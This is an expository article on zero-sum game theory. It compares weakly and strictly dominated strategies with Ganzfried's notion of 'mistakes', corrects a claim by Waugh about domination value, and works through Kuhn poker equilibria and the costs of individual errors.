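For the row player, R weakly dominates Q, because Q earns the same as R against R, P and S, and 1 less against Q. The column player's Q is not dominated at first. It earns 1 against the row player's Q. Only P does as well there, and P does worse than Q against S. Once the row player's Q is removed, however, the column player's R earns at least as much as Q against every remaining row, and 1 more against S. The column player's Q is then weakly dominated, and removing it leaves ordinary rock-paper-scissors.

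The value is zero, and the column player's only equilibrium strategy is to play R, P and S with equal probability. Against that strategy, the row player's Q earns an average of 1/3 × 0 + 1/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = 0. Q is weakly dominated, but she loses nothing by playing it, because it does worse than the strategy that dominates it only against a column that an equilibrium opponent never plays.

She can even use Q in equilibrium. Both of the following mixtures average zero against R, P and S, but they differ against column Q:

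- The equal mixture of R, P and S averages 1/3 × 0 + 1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0 = 1/3.
- The equal mixture of P, S and Q averages 1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0 + 1/3 × (−1) = 0.

There are also equilibrium strategies between these two. If the row player keeps P and S at 1/3 each and moves probability t from R to Q, her surplus against column Q is 1/3 − t. Any t up to 1/3 preserves the guarantee, so how much she gains from the column player's error depends on which equilibrium strategy she has chosen.

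The earlier proof fails at its first step if y′ only weakly dominates column j. In that case u(x\*, j) is at least u(x\*, y′), but it is greater only if x\* gives positive probability to some row against which y′ is strictly better. An equilibrium strategy that gives every row positive probability would therefore still profit. In RPSQ, column R is better than column Q only against row S, where it gives the row player 1 less, and it is worse against row Q. The mixture of P, S and Q plays rows S and Q with equal probability, so the two effects cancel.

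Row Q is also not a mistake in the sense used here, because an equilibrium strategy uses it. Ganzfried therefore defines a "strong mistake" as a strategy that no equilibrium uses, excluding equilibria with weakly dominated strategies. One way to find an equilibrium strategy that is not weakly dominated is to choose the one that earns the most against an opponent who plays every option with positive probability. Against a column player who chooses all four options equally often, the row player's equilibrium strategies earn an average of (1/3 − t)/4, which is highest at t = 0, the equal mixture of R, P and S.

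### What weak elimination keeps and what it loses

Eliminating weakly dominated strategies does not change the value of a zero-sum game. If the row player loses a weakly dominated row, she can move its probability to the strategy that dominates it and earn at least as much against every column. The most she can guarantee herself therefore does not fall, and it cannot rise because she has fewer strategies than before. The same reasoning applies to the column player.

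At least one equilibrium always survives elimination. Apt shows that any equilibrium of the reduced game, including one in mixed strategies, is also an equilibrium of the original. Other equilibria can disappear, as the mixture of P, S and Q does from RPSQ. In a zero-sum game, losing them doesn't change what a player earns against an equilibrium opponent, since all equilibria give the same payoffs, but it can change what the player earns against a weak opponent.

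In RPSQ, elimination discards an equilibrium strategy that gains nothing against column Q and keeps one that gains 1/3. Elimination can also discard an equilibrium strategy that gains more and keep one that gains less. *On the Complexity of Iterated Weak Dominance in Constant-Sum Games* (Brandt, Brill and colleagues, 2010) gives a small game in which the order of elimination matters.

| | Left | Right |
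|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1 | 1 |
| **Middle** | 0 | 1 |
| **Bottom** | 1 | 0 |

Top always earns 1, the highest payoff in the game, so the value is 1. Top weakly dominates both other rows. Eliminating Middle first leaves Top and Bottom. The column player then loses 1 against either row by playing Left, but loses 1 against Top and 0 against Bottom by playing Right. Right therefore weakly dominates Left, and further elimination leaves only Top and Right. Eliminating Bottom first leads to Top and Left by the same reasoning. If Middle and Bottom are both eliminated before either column, both columns survive because they give the same payoff against Top.

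The column player never loses more than 1, whichever strategy he uses, so all his strategies are equilibrium strategies. But they differ in how much they gain from the row player's errors. If she chooses Middle, she earns 0 against Left and 1 against Right. A column player who simplifies the game by removing Middle first assumes that she will never choose it. He is left with only Right, having discarded the strategies that would profit if she did. A coin toss between Left and Right, for example, would limit her to 1/2 on average with either of her inferior rows.

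This kind of order dependence is limited in zero-sum games. *Order independence for iterated weak dominance* (Marx and Swinkels, 1997) identifies a class of games in which order makes no real difference, and Brandt and colleagues note that this class includes constant-sum games, and therefore zero-sum games. Any two games left after full elimination have the same payoffs, apart from duplicate strategies and the names of the strategies. In the example, Left and Right are duplicates once only Top remains, even though their payoffs differ against the eliminated rows.

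In games that are not zero-sum, weak elimination can change the equilibrium payoffs. Apt adds a third option, Edge, to Matching Pennies, a game in which each player shows heads or tails and one of them wins if the two match. If either player chooses Edge, both lose 1. Both players choosing Edge is an equilibrium, with a payoff of −1 each. Weak elimination removes this equilibrium and leaves Matching Pennies, where each player's average payoff in equilibrium is zero.

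### Deciding what can be eliminated

The order of elimination does not affect the result under strict dominance, so a computer can remove dominated strategies as it finds them until none are left. This takes a modest number of steps even in a large matrix. Under weak dominance, a strategy may survive one order and be removed in another. Conitzer and Sandholm proved that, for two-player games in general, deciding whether any order removes a given strategy is NP-complete. A proposed order is quick to check, but no known method quickly finds an order that works in every case where one exists.

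Brandt and colleagues found that the same question is much easier in constant-sum games, at least when the dominating strategies are pure. To test a strategy, their method lists every pair of an alternative strategy and an opponent's strategy against which the alternative does better. For each pair, it protects both strategies and removes other dominated strategies in any order. The tested strategy is eliminable if at least one of these runs removes it. In the game above, a test of Left would protect Right and Bottom and remove Middle, after which Right dominates Left. The method works because, in a constant-sum game, removing other strategies early can delay an elimination but cannot prevent it while the protected pair remains.

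Deciding whether elimination can lead to one particular smaller game is harder. Brandt and colleagues proved that this problem is NP-complete even if every outcome is a win for one player and a loss for the other. In the games they construct for the proof, choosing which column to remove first corresponds to setting a logical variable to true or false, so finding the right order means solving a logic puzzle. They left open whether one can quickly decide if a constant-sum game can be reduced to one strategy for each player.

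Brandt, Brill and Suksompong (2026), in *The Computational Complexity of Weak Saddles in Zero-Sum Games*, prove a similar result for another way of shrinking a game. A weak saddle is a minimal pair of strategy sets, one for each player, such that for each strategy outside a player's set, some strategy inside it does at least as well against everything in the opponent's set. Finding a weak saddle is NP-hard, even in win-lose games. The difficulty is in determining exactly which strategies a process of elimination can leave. Linear programming still quickly finds the value of a payoff matrix and one equilibrium strategy.

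### How often strategies are dominated

*Dominated Actions in Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) describes repeated elimination of dominated strategies as a common first step in solving a game. How much it helps depends on how many strategies are dominated. Ganzfried counted the dominated strategies in zero-sum games with random payoffs between −1 and 1. The table shows the average number per player.

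| Strategies per player | Strictly dominated | Removed by repeated strict elimination |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.639 | 0.936 |
| 5 | 0.522 | 0.772 |
| 10 | 0.079 | 0.089 |
| 20 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 30 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 0 | 0 |

The decline follows from the definition of dominance. In a random game with n columns, one row beats another in every column with probability 1/2ⁿ. With three strategies each, each of the other two rows dominates a given row with probability 1/8, and the probability that both do is 1/27. The expected number of dominated rows is 3 × (2/8 − 1/27) ≈ 0.639, in line with Ganzfried's count. With 20 strategies each, there are 380 ordered pairs of rows, and the probability of dominance is about one in a million for each pair, so the expected number is below 0.0004.

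This calculation covers only dominance by another pure strategy, and dominance by a mixed strategy is somewhat more common. Real games are also not random, and the rules of poker, for example, make a few actions plainly inferior. Still, Ganzfried found far more mistakes than dominated strategies in the same random games, so elimination identifies only a small part of the mistakes an equilibrium player can profit from.

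## A game with nothing to eliminate, in which the equilibrium still profits

An equilibrium player gains from every strategy that strict elimination removes, but can also gain against an opponent who avoids all such strategies. Waugh claims otherwise in a chapter on measuring the quality of poker strategies. He writes that an equilibrium strategy leaves an opponent "indifferent to all non-iteratively dominated strategies", so that anyone who plays only those strategies will tie with it on average.

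Waugh began with a contrast between rock-paper-scissors, where an equilibrium player gains nothing on average against any opponent, and poker, where programs that play close to equilibrium do well without adapting to their opponents. He suggested that the difference might arise because poker has dominated strategies and rock-paper-scissors has none.

An equilibrium strategy leaves the opponent indifferent among all the pure strategies he uses in equilibrium. The claim extends this to every strategy that survives elimination, which can be a larger set.

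### A two-by-three counterexample

In this game, as before, the column player pays the row player the number in the chosen cell.

| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 4 | 0 | −1 |
| **B** | 0 | 4 | 6 |

If the row player chooses A with probability p, she averages 4p against x, 4 − 4p against y and −p + 6(1 − p) = 6 − 7p against z. At p = 1/2 these averages are 2, 2 and 2.5. A smaller p lowers her average against x, and a larger p lowers her average against y, so no other mixture guarantees her 2. The column player can hold her to 2 by playing x and y with probability 1/2 each, because each row then averages 2. The value of the game is therefore 2, and her only equilibrium strategy is to play A and B equally often.

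This strategy has a surplus of 0.5 against column z, so no equilibrium strategy of the column player uses z. If he chooses z one round in ten, an equilibrium player earns an average of 2.05 a round from him. But z is not dominated, as his average losses against different row players show.

| Probability of A | Cost of x | Cost of y | Cost of z | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 6 | x |
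| 0.4 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 3.2 | x |
| 0.6 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 1.8 | y |
| 0.8 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | z |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | −1 | z |

Eliminating dominated strategies removes nothing from this game, whether the dominance is strict or weak and whether or not it allows mixtures. Each column is the only best response to some mixture of A and B. When the row player chooses A 80% of the time, for example, the column player loses less with z than with any other strategy. A strategy that dominated z, even weakly, would lose no more than z against either row, and therefore no more against that mixture, so no such strategy exists. The same argument applies to x and y. Neither row dominates the other, since A earns more against x and B earns more against y and z.

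Column z is a sensible choice against a row player who chooses A more than two-thirds of the time, since 6 − 7p is then less than 4 − 4p. In the three-by-three game of the previous section, a column player could justify the eliminated column c only by expecting a strictly dominated row. Here he can justify z with a chain of expectations that never relies on a dominated choice:

- He chooses z because he expects A.
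- She would choose A if she expected x.
- He would choose x if he expected B.
- She would choose B if she expected z, which brings the chain back to its start.

Each step is a best response to the next, so a column player can choose z while believing that his opponent is rational, that she believes he is rational, and so on without limit. His mistake is to misjudge how often she chooses A. Dominance excludes only choices that no forecast could justify, so it cannot exclude z.

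Against a column player who always chooses z, the equilibrium player wins 6 half the time and loses 1 half the time. She earns an average of 0.5 a round more than the value of the game, with a standard deviation of 3.5 a round, so her expected gain over the value takes 196 rounds to reach twice the standard deviation of her total winnings. She could earn 6 every round by always choosing B, but she would earn nothing if he moved to x.

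### Other games that contradict the claim

In Raghavan's card-guessing game, a guesser who counts up from 1 pays an equilibrium picker 1/5 more than the value on average, even though no other plan dominates counting up. Counting up costs 1 when the card is 1. The only other plan that costs 1 in that case is to guess 1, 3 and then 2, which costs more when the card is 2. If the guesser thinks the card is 1 with probability 0.6, 2 with probability 0.3 and 3 with probability 0.1, counting up is his best plan. It costs 1.5 on average, and the next best plans cost 1.7.

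Waugh's own chapter contains another counterexample. Shortly before stating the claim, he uses the following rows to show that giving a player a new option can prevent a strategy from being eliminated.

| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 5 |
| **B** | 0 | 6 |
| **C** | 2 | 0 |

With only rows A and B, the column player always loses less with column a than with b, so b is eliminated. A then earns more than B, so B is eliminated too. Adding row C gives the column player a reason to choose b, because against C he loses 0 with b and 2 with a. B is then no longer eliminated.

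However, B still earns less than the value of the game against an equilibrium player, even though nothing in this three-row game is dominated. The column player's equilibrium strategy is to choose a with probability 5/6. Against it, rows A and C each average 5/3, which is the value of the game, while B averages 5/6 × 0 + 1/6 × 6 = 1, or 2/3 less. Waugh then adds a fourth row that makes B iteratively dominated again.

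### A game with many mistakes and no dominated strategies

A player can have any number of mistakes without having a single dominated strategy. Suppose the row player chooses A or B, and the column player forecasts the probability of A. His forecast t can be 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%. He pays 4(1 − t)² if she chooses A and 4t² if she chooses B, which is four times the square of his error. If she chooses A with probability p, his average cost is

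p × 4(1 − t)² + (1 − p) × 4t² = 4p(1 − p) + 4(p − t)².

The first term depends only on her choice, and the second is zero only if his forecast is exactly right. Each forecast is therefore the only best response to a row player who chooses A with the forecast probability, so no forecast is dominated.

The row player can guarantee herself 1 by choosing A half the time, which makes the first term equal to 1. The column player can hold her to 1 by forecasting 50%, because he then loses exactly 1 whatever she does. The value of the game is therefore 1. The table shows how much he loses with each forecast when she plays the equal mixture.

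| Forecast | Average cost | Surplus of the equal mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0 |
| 40% or 60% | 1.04 | 0.04 |
| 30% or 70% | 1.16 | 0.16 |
| 20% or 80% | 1.36 | 0.36 |
| 10% or 90% | 1.64 | 0.64 |
| 0% or 100% | 2 | 1 |

Ten of the eleven forecasts are mistakes. If he could forecast in steps of one percentage point, 100 of the 101 would be mistakes, and still none would be dominated.

With forecasts in steps of 10 points, the row player has other equilibrium strategies. She can choose A with any probability from 45% to 55% and still average at least 1 against every forecast. At 55% she gains 0.08 from a forecast of 40% but nothing from a forecast of 60%, and at 45% the reverse is true.

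### Gifts and mistakes

A better test than dominance for whether an equilibrium player can gain is therefore whether the opponent plays a gift, a term Jeary and Turrini take from *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015). A strategy is a gift if the other player has an equilibrium strategy to which it is not a best response. A best response to an equilibrium strategy holds that strategy to exactly the value of the game, so some equilibrium strategy earns more than the value against a gift. Column z is a gift, as is every forecast except 50%. Ganzfried and Sandholm use gifts in algorithms that decide when a player can safely exploit an opponent.

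A pure strategy is a gift exactly when it is a mistake, even though gifts are defined in terms of the opponent's equilibrium strategies and mistakes in terms of the player's own.

One direction is already familiar. If any equilibrium strategy uses a pure strategy, that pure strategy has no surplus, so every pure gift is a mistake. The other direction is Raghavan's equalizer theorem. It follows from Farkas's lemma, a basic result about linear inequalities. Subtract the value from every payoff, so that the value of the new game is zero, and take any column. Exactly one of the following is then true:

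- The row player can put non-negative weights on her rows so that the weighted total is at least zero in every column and greater than zero in the chosen one.
- The column player can put non-negative weights on his columns, including a positive weight on the chosen one, so that the weighted total is at most zero in every row.

Dividing the weights by their sum gives a mixed strategy. In the first case, this strategy is an equilibrium strategy for the row player that has a surplus against the column, so the column is a gift. In the second case, the strategy is an equilibrium strategy for the column player that uses the column, so the column is not a mistake. Every column therefore belongs to exactly one of the two groups, and so does every row. This property is called strict complementarity.

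The row player may need different equilibrium strategies to gain from different mistakes, but she can combine them. For each of the column player's mistakes, she picks an equilibrium strategy that has a surplus against it, and then she averages the strategies she picked. The average is still an equilibrium strategy, because every strategy in it guarantees the value. It has a surplus against every mistake, because at least one strategy in it does and none has a negative surplus. In the forecasting game, the average of the 45% and 55% strategies is the equal mixture, which gains from all ten wrong forecasts. If the row player has only one equilibrium strategy, as in the game with column z, that strategy gains from every mistake.

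By the surplus formula, a mixed strategy is a gift exactly when it includes at least one mistake, so no strategy in rock-paper-scissors is a gift.

Ganzfried describes this as a difference between two ways of playing badly. A player can make a choice that is never worth making, or can mix reasonable choices in the wrong proportions and so become predictable. An equilibrium strategy can gain only from the first kind of error. Any strategy that gains from the second is itself exploitable, because every equilibrium strategy earns exactly the value of the game against an opponent who makes no mistakes.

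### Testing whether a strategy is a mistake

Comparing payoffs is enough to check for dominance, but identifying a mistake requires solving the game. Ganzfried gives a test that uses two linear programs, which are problems of maximising or minimising a weighted sum of unknowns subject to linear constraints.

1. Find the value of the game. For the column player, this means choosing probabilities that minimise his largest average cost against any row.
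2. Among the probabilities that hold every row to the value, find those that give the tested strategy the highest probability. If that highest probability is zero, the strategy is a mistake.

In the two-by-three game, the first program gives a value of 2. Write q₁, q₂ and q₃ for the probabilities of x, y and z. The second program then maximises q₃ subject to

4q₁ − q₃ ≤ 2 and 4q₂ + 6q₃ ≤ 2,

with q₁ + q₂ + q₃ = 1 and no negative probabilities. Taking half of each inequality and adding them gives 2q₁ + 2q₂ + 2.5q₃ ≤ 2. Since the probabilities add up to one, the left side equals 2 + 0.5q₃, so q₃ must be zero and z is a mistake. The two halves in this calculation are the row player's equilibrium probabilities, and the 0.5 is her surplus against z.

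The first program runs only once, and the second runs once for each strategy tested. Both take modest time relative to the size of the payoff matrix. Ganzfried adapts the test to sequential games by using variables for sequences of a player's actions instead of complete plans, which keeps the programs much smaller. Deciding whether a strategy is a mistake is NP-hard in two-player games that are not zero-sum, even symmetric ones.

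Finding a game's mistakes requires solving the game, so removing them is not a useful shortcut to a solution. Removing them can also make a bad strategy look safe. Ganzfried proves that every equilibrium of the original game remains an equilibrium after a mistake is removed, but new equilibria can appear, which cannot happen when strictly dominated strategies are removed. In the forecasting game, removing all ten mistakes leaves only the forecast of 50%, which gives the row player 1 whatever she does. Always choosing A is then an equilibrium strategy, although in the full game it would earn her nothing against a column player who forecasts 100%.

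### How many mistakes elimination misses

Ganzfried counted mistakes in the same random zero-sum games in which he counted dominated strategies. He averaged over 10,000 games for each of the two smallest sizes, 1,000 for each of the next two and 100 for each of the largest two. The table compares the average numbers per player.

| Strategies per player | Removed by repeated strict elimination | Mistakes | Mistakes as a share of all strategies |
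|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.936 | 1.201 | 40% |
| 5 | 0.772 | 2.231 | 45% |
| 10 | 0.089 | 4.729 | 47% |
| 20 | 0.001 | 9.742 | 49% |
| 30 | 0 | 14.92 | 50% |
| 50 | 0 | 24.85 | 50% |

Elimination finds 78% of the mistakes in the three-by-three games, 35% in the five-by-five games and less than 2% in the ten-by-ten games. In the largest games it finds none, although about half of each player's strategies are mistakes.

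Allowing mixtures to dominate would make almost no difference in the largest games. Each column in a 50-by-50 game has 12 rows against which it does best, and its average payoff to the column player over those rows is typically about 0.75. Every other column averages close to zero over the same rows, with a standard deviation of about 0.17, so it is very unlikely to do as well. If the row player mixes equally among those 12 rows, the original column is almost certainly the best response, so no mixture dominates it. Almost every column in a large random game is therefore like z, a good reply to some opponent but often a mistake against an equilibrium player.

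The share of strategies that are mistakes depends on how many strategies each player uses in equilibrium. With random payoffs, the equilibrium is almost certainly unique and both players use the same number of pure strategies. If the row player mixes k rows, she has k − 1 probabilities to adjust, so she can give the column player the same expected payoff from at most k columns, except by coincidence. The same limit applies to the column player.

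In a three-by-three game, each player uses only one strategy if some cell is the lowest in its row and the highest in its column. A given cell meets this condition in 4 of the 120 possible orderings of the five numbers in its row and column, so with nine cells the probability is 9 × 4/120 = 30%. In these games, each player's other two strategies are mistakes. For the average number of mistakes per player to be 1.2 across all games, each player must have one mistake in about 60% of games and none in about 10%.

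In larger games, there are many more ways for each player to use about half of their strategies than to use only a few or nearly all. With ten strategies each, there are 100 ways to choose one strategy for each player and 63,504 ways to choose five for each. These combinations are not all equally likely to form an equilibrium, but the difference in numbers roughly explains why the share approaches one half.

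The experiment counts mistakes without measuring their cost, and the share of mistakes in a real game may be quite different.

### What remains of the domination value

Waugh based a measure of strategy quality, the domination value, on his claim. It is the most a strategy can lose, relative to the value of the game, against any equilibrium strategy of the opponent. It is never larger than the exploitability, which is the same maximum taken over all of the opponent's strategies. The table gives both for several strategies from the games above and in previous sections.

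| Game | Strategy | Dominated or iteratively dominated? | Domination value | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock-paper-scissors | Always rock | No | 0 | 1 |
| Two-by-three game | Always x | No | 0 | 2 |
| Two-by-three game | Always z | No | 0.5 | 4 |
| Guessing game | Always count up | No | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Forecasting game | Always forecast 40% | No | 0.08 | 0.44 |
| Three-by-three game | Always c | Yes, strictly | 2 | 2.5 |
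| RPSQ, column player | Always Q | Yes, weakly | 1/3 | 1 |
| RPSQ, row player | Always Q | Yes, weakly | 0 | 1 |

Waugh states incorrectly that a strategy has a domination value of zero if it avoids everything iteratively dominated. Column z, counting up and the 40% forecast are counterexamples. He also states that no equilibrium strategy plays a dominated strategy, which is true only of strict dominance. His definition allows ties, and the row player in RPSQ (rock-paper-scissors with a fourth option, Q) has an equilibrium strategy that uses the weakly dominated Q.

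The domination value does not depend on either statement, because its definition refers only to equilibrium strategies. By strict complementarity, it is positive exactly when a strategy includes at least one mistake. It therefore measures how much a strategy loses through mistakes, as Waugh intended, even though many of those mistakes are not dominated. Neither statement affects his finding that it predicted the results of a small poker tournament much better than exploitability did.

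Computing the domination value requires solving a linear program about as large as the one that solves the game, so Waugh could use it only in small games. The domination value also assumes that the opponent plays the equilibrium strategy that gains the most, and an actual opponent may play one that gains less. In the forecasting game, a column player who always forecasts 40% loses 0.08 to a row player who chooses A 55% of the time, 0.04 to one who chooses it half the time, and nothing to one who chooses it 45% of the time.

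The domination value of a mixture can also be lower than that of each strategy in it. Forecasts of 40% and 60% each have a domination value of 0.08, but a column player who tosses a coin between them loses only 0.04 to any equilibrium strategy. The row player cannot choose A 55% of the time against one forecast and 45% against the other, because she has to choose before she knows which forecast he made.

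## Three-card poker: which errors each equilibrium punishes

Waugh's claim that a player who avoids dominated strategies will tie with an equilibrium opponent fails in several small games. If weakly dominated strategies count as dominated, it holds in Kuhn poker, the simplest standard model of poker, which Harold Kuhn published in 1950. The first player in Kuhn poker has a range of equilibrium strategies. They all earn the same against an equilibrium opponent, but they gain from different errors by other opponents.

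### The rules and the solution

The deck consists of a Jack, a Queen and a King, in rising order. Each player puts one chip into the pot and receives one card, and the third card stays hidden. The first player either bets one more chip or checks, which means passing without a bet. If she bets, the second player can call by matching her chip, or fold and give up the pot. If she checks, he can check too or bet one chip, and if he bets, she must call or fold. If nobody folds, the higher card wins. The winner gains 2 chips after a bet and a call, and 1 chip otherwise.

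Suppose for now that both players fold the Jack to a bet, call with the King and never bet the Queen, and that the second player always bets the King after a check. The first player still has to decide how often to bluff with the Jack, how often to bet the King, and how often to call with the Queen after checking. Let α be the probability that she bets the Jack. She can set the other two so that the second player gains nothing from either of his remaining choices:

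- If he holds the Queen and she bets, calling instead of folding gains him 3 chips when she has the Jack and costs him 1 when she has the King. The two effects cancel if she bets the King three times as often as the Jack, so she bets it with probability 3α.
- If he holds the Jack and she checks, a bluff gains him 2 chips when she folds the Queen. It costs him 1 when she calls with the Queen or has the King. If she calls with the Queen with probability c, the effects cancel when 2(1 − c) = c + (1 − 3α), which gives c = α + 1/3.

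Since 3α is a probability, α can be anything from 0 to 1/3. At α = 0 she never bets. At α = 1/3 she bets every King, bluffs with a third of her Jacks and calls with the Queen two-thirds of the time.

The second player has only one equilibrium strategy. Let y be the probability that he calls a bet with the Queen. The first player's bluff with the Jack gains 2 chips if he folds the Queen and costs 1 if he calls with it or has the King, so it breaks even when 2(1 − y) = y + 1, or y = 1/3. Her call with the Queen gains 3 chips against a bluff and costs 1 against the King. He always bets the King, so he must bluff with the Jack 1/3 of the time to make her calls break even. She then does equally well by betting or checking the King, because a bet earns an extra chip when he calls with the Queen, a check earns one when he bluffs with the Jack, and he does each with probability 1/3.

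Against this strategy the first player averages −1 with the Jack, −1/3 with the Queen and 7/6 with the King. The average of the three is −1/18, the value of the game to her. Acting first is a small disadvantage because the second player sees her choice before making his own.

### Two rounds of elimination

A pure strategy in poker is a complete plan, but players usually think about one action at a time. *Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2013) defines an action as strictly dominated if some alternative plan earns more from that decision onwards against every opposing strategy that could lead to the decision.

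For either player facing a bet, two actions are always worse than the alternative. Calling with the Jack loses 2 chips instead of 1, and folding the King loses 1 chip instead of winning 2. Checking the King after the first player has checked is only weakly dominated, because betting also wins 1 chip if she folds but wins 2 if she calls.

Betting the Queen becomes dominated in the second round of elimination, when the opponent always folds the Jack to a bet and always calls with the King. The bet then wins no extra chip from the Jack and never makes the King fold. For the first player, it wins 1 or loses 2, an average of −1/2. If she instead checks and calls any bet with probability 2/3, she averages exactly 1 against the Jack even if the opponent bluffs, because 2/3 × 2 − 1/3 × 1 = 1. Against the King she loses at most 5/3 on average. Her overall average with the Queen is therefore at least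 (1 − 5/3)/2 = −1/3, so checking and calling with this probability strictly dominates betting.

The dominance is again weak for the second player. If he bets the Queen after a check, he wins 1 from the Jack, as he would by checking, but loses 2 to the King instead of 1. Betting therefore does as well as checking against an opponent who never checks the King.

After elimination, each player is left with exactly the choices that the other's equilibrium strategy makes equally good. Every remaining strategy therefore earns the same against an equilibrium opponent as an equilibrium strategy would, as Waugh expected.

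Whether an equilibrium strategy gains from an eliminated action, such as calling with the Jack, depends on how often it leads the opponent to the decision where that action is available. Every equilibrium strategy gains against a strictly dominated strategy, but a strategy that includes calling with the Jack is not strictly dominated, because the first player might never bet. *Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games* proves only that a strategy is weakly dominated if it sometimes reaches and takes a dominated action.

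### What each error costs

The six possible deals are equally likely, and the second player acts only once in a hand, so the loss from each error is easy to calculate.

Calling with the Jack costs the second player one chip when the first player bets the King. This happens with probability 1/6 × 3α, so the average cost is α/2 chips a hand. Folding the King costs him three chips when she bluffs with the Jack, which happens with probability 1/6 × α, so the average cost is also α/2. Betting the Queen after a check costs him one chip when she has checked the King, for an average of (1 − 3α)/6. Checking the King after a check costs him one chip when she would have called with the Queen, for an average of (α + 1/3)/6.

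The table gives these costs in chips per hand for a second player who makes the error at every opportunity.

| Second player's error | Cost | α = 0 | α = 1/6 | α = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls a bet with the Jack | α/2 | 0 | 1/12 | 1/6 |
| Folds the King to a bet | α/2 | 0 | 1/12 | 1/6 |
| Bets the Queen after a check | (1 − 3α)/6 | 1/6 | 1/12 | 0 |
| Checks the King after a check | (1 + 3α)/18 | 1/18 | 1/12 | 1/9 |

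If the first player uses α = 0, she never bets, so she gains nothing from an opponent who responds badly to bets. If she uses α = 1/3, she never checks the King, so she gains nothing when he bets the Queen. With any value in between, she gains from all four errors, and with α = 1/6 she gains equally from each.

These differences can decide whether the first player wins or loses on average. If the second player always bets the Queen after a check and plays well otherwise, the first player earns 1/6 − 1/18 = 1/9 a hand with α = 0 but still loses 1/18 a hand with α = 1/3.

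If she knew how often he made each error, she could choose the most profitable equilibrium strategy without giving up her guarantee. Suppose he calls with the Jack at rate a, folds the King at rate f, bets the Queen at rate q and checks the King at rate k. Her surplus changes by (a + f − q)/2 + k/6 for each unit of α. Since this amount does not depend on α, her best choice is α = 1/3 if a + f + k/3 is greater than q, and α = 0 if it is smaller. If she doesn't know his error rates, a value between these two extremes ensures that she gains something from any of these errors.

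The second player has only one equilibrium strategy, and it gains from all three of the first player's errors. Betting the Queen costs her 1/18 a hand. Always checking the Jack and then calling costs her 1/6, as does always checking the King and then folding.

### A tournament between six strategies

Gibson's (2014) comparison of six Kuhn poker strategies in *Regret Minimization in Games* shows how much a player gains just by avoiding dominated actions. Gibson calculated each strategy's expected winnings, averaged over both seats. One strategy chose every action at random. A second, ND, never called with the Jack or folded the King but was otherwise random. A third, NID, also avoided betting the Queen as first player. The other three were equilibrium strategies with α = 0, 1/6 and 1/3. The results are in thousandths of a chip per hand for the player named on the left.

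| | Overall | Exploitability | Against random | Against ND | Against NID | Against α = 0 | Against α = 1/6 | Against α = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Random** | −171 | 458 | – | −250 | −187 | −111 | −139 | −167 |
| **ND** | 13 | 188 | 250 | – | −21 | −69 | −56 | −42 |
| **NID** | 17 | 167 | 187 | 21 | – | −56 | −42 | −28 |
| **α = 0** | 47 | 0 | 111 | 69 | 56 | – | 0 | 0 |
| **α = 1/6** | 47 | 0 | 139 | 56 | 42 | 0 | – | 0 |
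| **α = 1/3** | 47 | 0 | 167 | 42 | 28 | 0 | 0 | – |

NID avoids only strictly dominated actions, so as second player it still bets the Queen half the time and checks the King half the time. Against α = 0, it loses 1/2 × 1/6 + 1/2 × 1/18 = 1/9 of a chip a hand in that seat through these two errors. It makes no errors as first player, so its average loss over both seats is 1/18 of a chip a hand, or about 56 thousandths. The same calculation reproduces all the other results against equilibrium strategies.

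No equilibrium strategy is best against every opponent. Of the three, α = 1/3 wins the most from the random player, who often responds badly to bets, and α = 0 wins the most from ND and NID, who make their errors after a check. These differences cancel almost exactly across these opponents, and all three strategies average 47. ND wins more from the random player than any equilibrium strategy does, but loses to everyone else.

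The exploitability column shows how much the weaker players would lose to a best response. NID would lose 167, but it lost at most 56 to an equilibrium opponent. Most of its weakness comes from mixing its sensible options in the wrong proportions.

In an earlier version of the tournament, reported in *Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, NID instead tied exactly with all three equilibrium strategies and finished first overall, with 43 against their 33 to 36. The published figures fit players that also avoided the weakly dominated actions. That version of NID never bet the Queen in either seat and never checked the King as second player, so it made no mistakes. It won 187 from the random player, more than any equilibrium strategy did.

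That NID was still exploitable, however. It chose each option half the time in every decision that remained, and a best response would have won about 83 thousandths a hand from it. It came first because no opponent in the tournament adapted to its play.

### More than three cards

Waugh's claim fails once the deck has a fourth card. Ganzfried counted dominated actions and mistakes in versions of Kuhn poker with larger decks, where the cards are numbered from 1 and the other rules are unchanged.

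| Cards in the deck | Actions per player | Dominated, first player | Dominated, second player | Mistakes, first player | Mistakes, second player |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| 5 | 20 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| 10 | 40 | 2 | 3 | 11 | 14 |
| 20 | 80 | 2 | 3 | 21 | 31 |
| 30 | 120 | 2 | 3 | 29 | 46 |
| 50 | 200 | 2 | 3 | 49 | 64 |
| 100 | 400 | 2 | 3 | 93 | 93 |

In every row, the dominated actions are calling with the lowest card, folding the highest and, for the second player, checking the highest after a check. With 100 cards, almost a quarter of each player's actions are mistakes, but only two or three of them are dominated.

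With four cards, the second round of elimination disappears because a bet with a middle card can work. Betting card 2 might make an opponent with card 3 fold, and betting card 3 might get a call from an opponent with card 2. In the three-card game, betting the Queen could not make a better hand fold or get a call from a worse one once the opponent always folded the Jack and always called with the King.

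The four-card game is small enough to solve by hand, and the solution shows what an undominated mistake costs. The first player's equilibrium strategy is to:

- bet card 1 a quarter of the time and otherwise check and fold;
- check card 2 and call a quarter of the time;
- check card 3 and always call;
- bet card 4 three-quarters of the time and otherwise check and call.

One equilibrium strategy for the second player is to fold cards 1 and 2 to a bet and call with cards 3 and 4. After a check, he always bets with card 4, bets half the time with cards 1 and 3, and never bets with card 2. The table shows the most each player can average with each card against the other's strategy.

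| Card held | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | −2/3 | −1/2 |
| 3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| 4 | 4/3 | 3/2 |
| Average | −1/24 | 1/24 |

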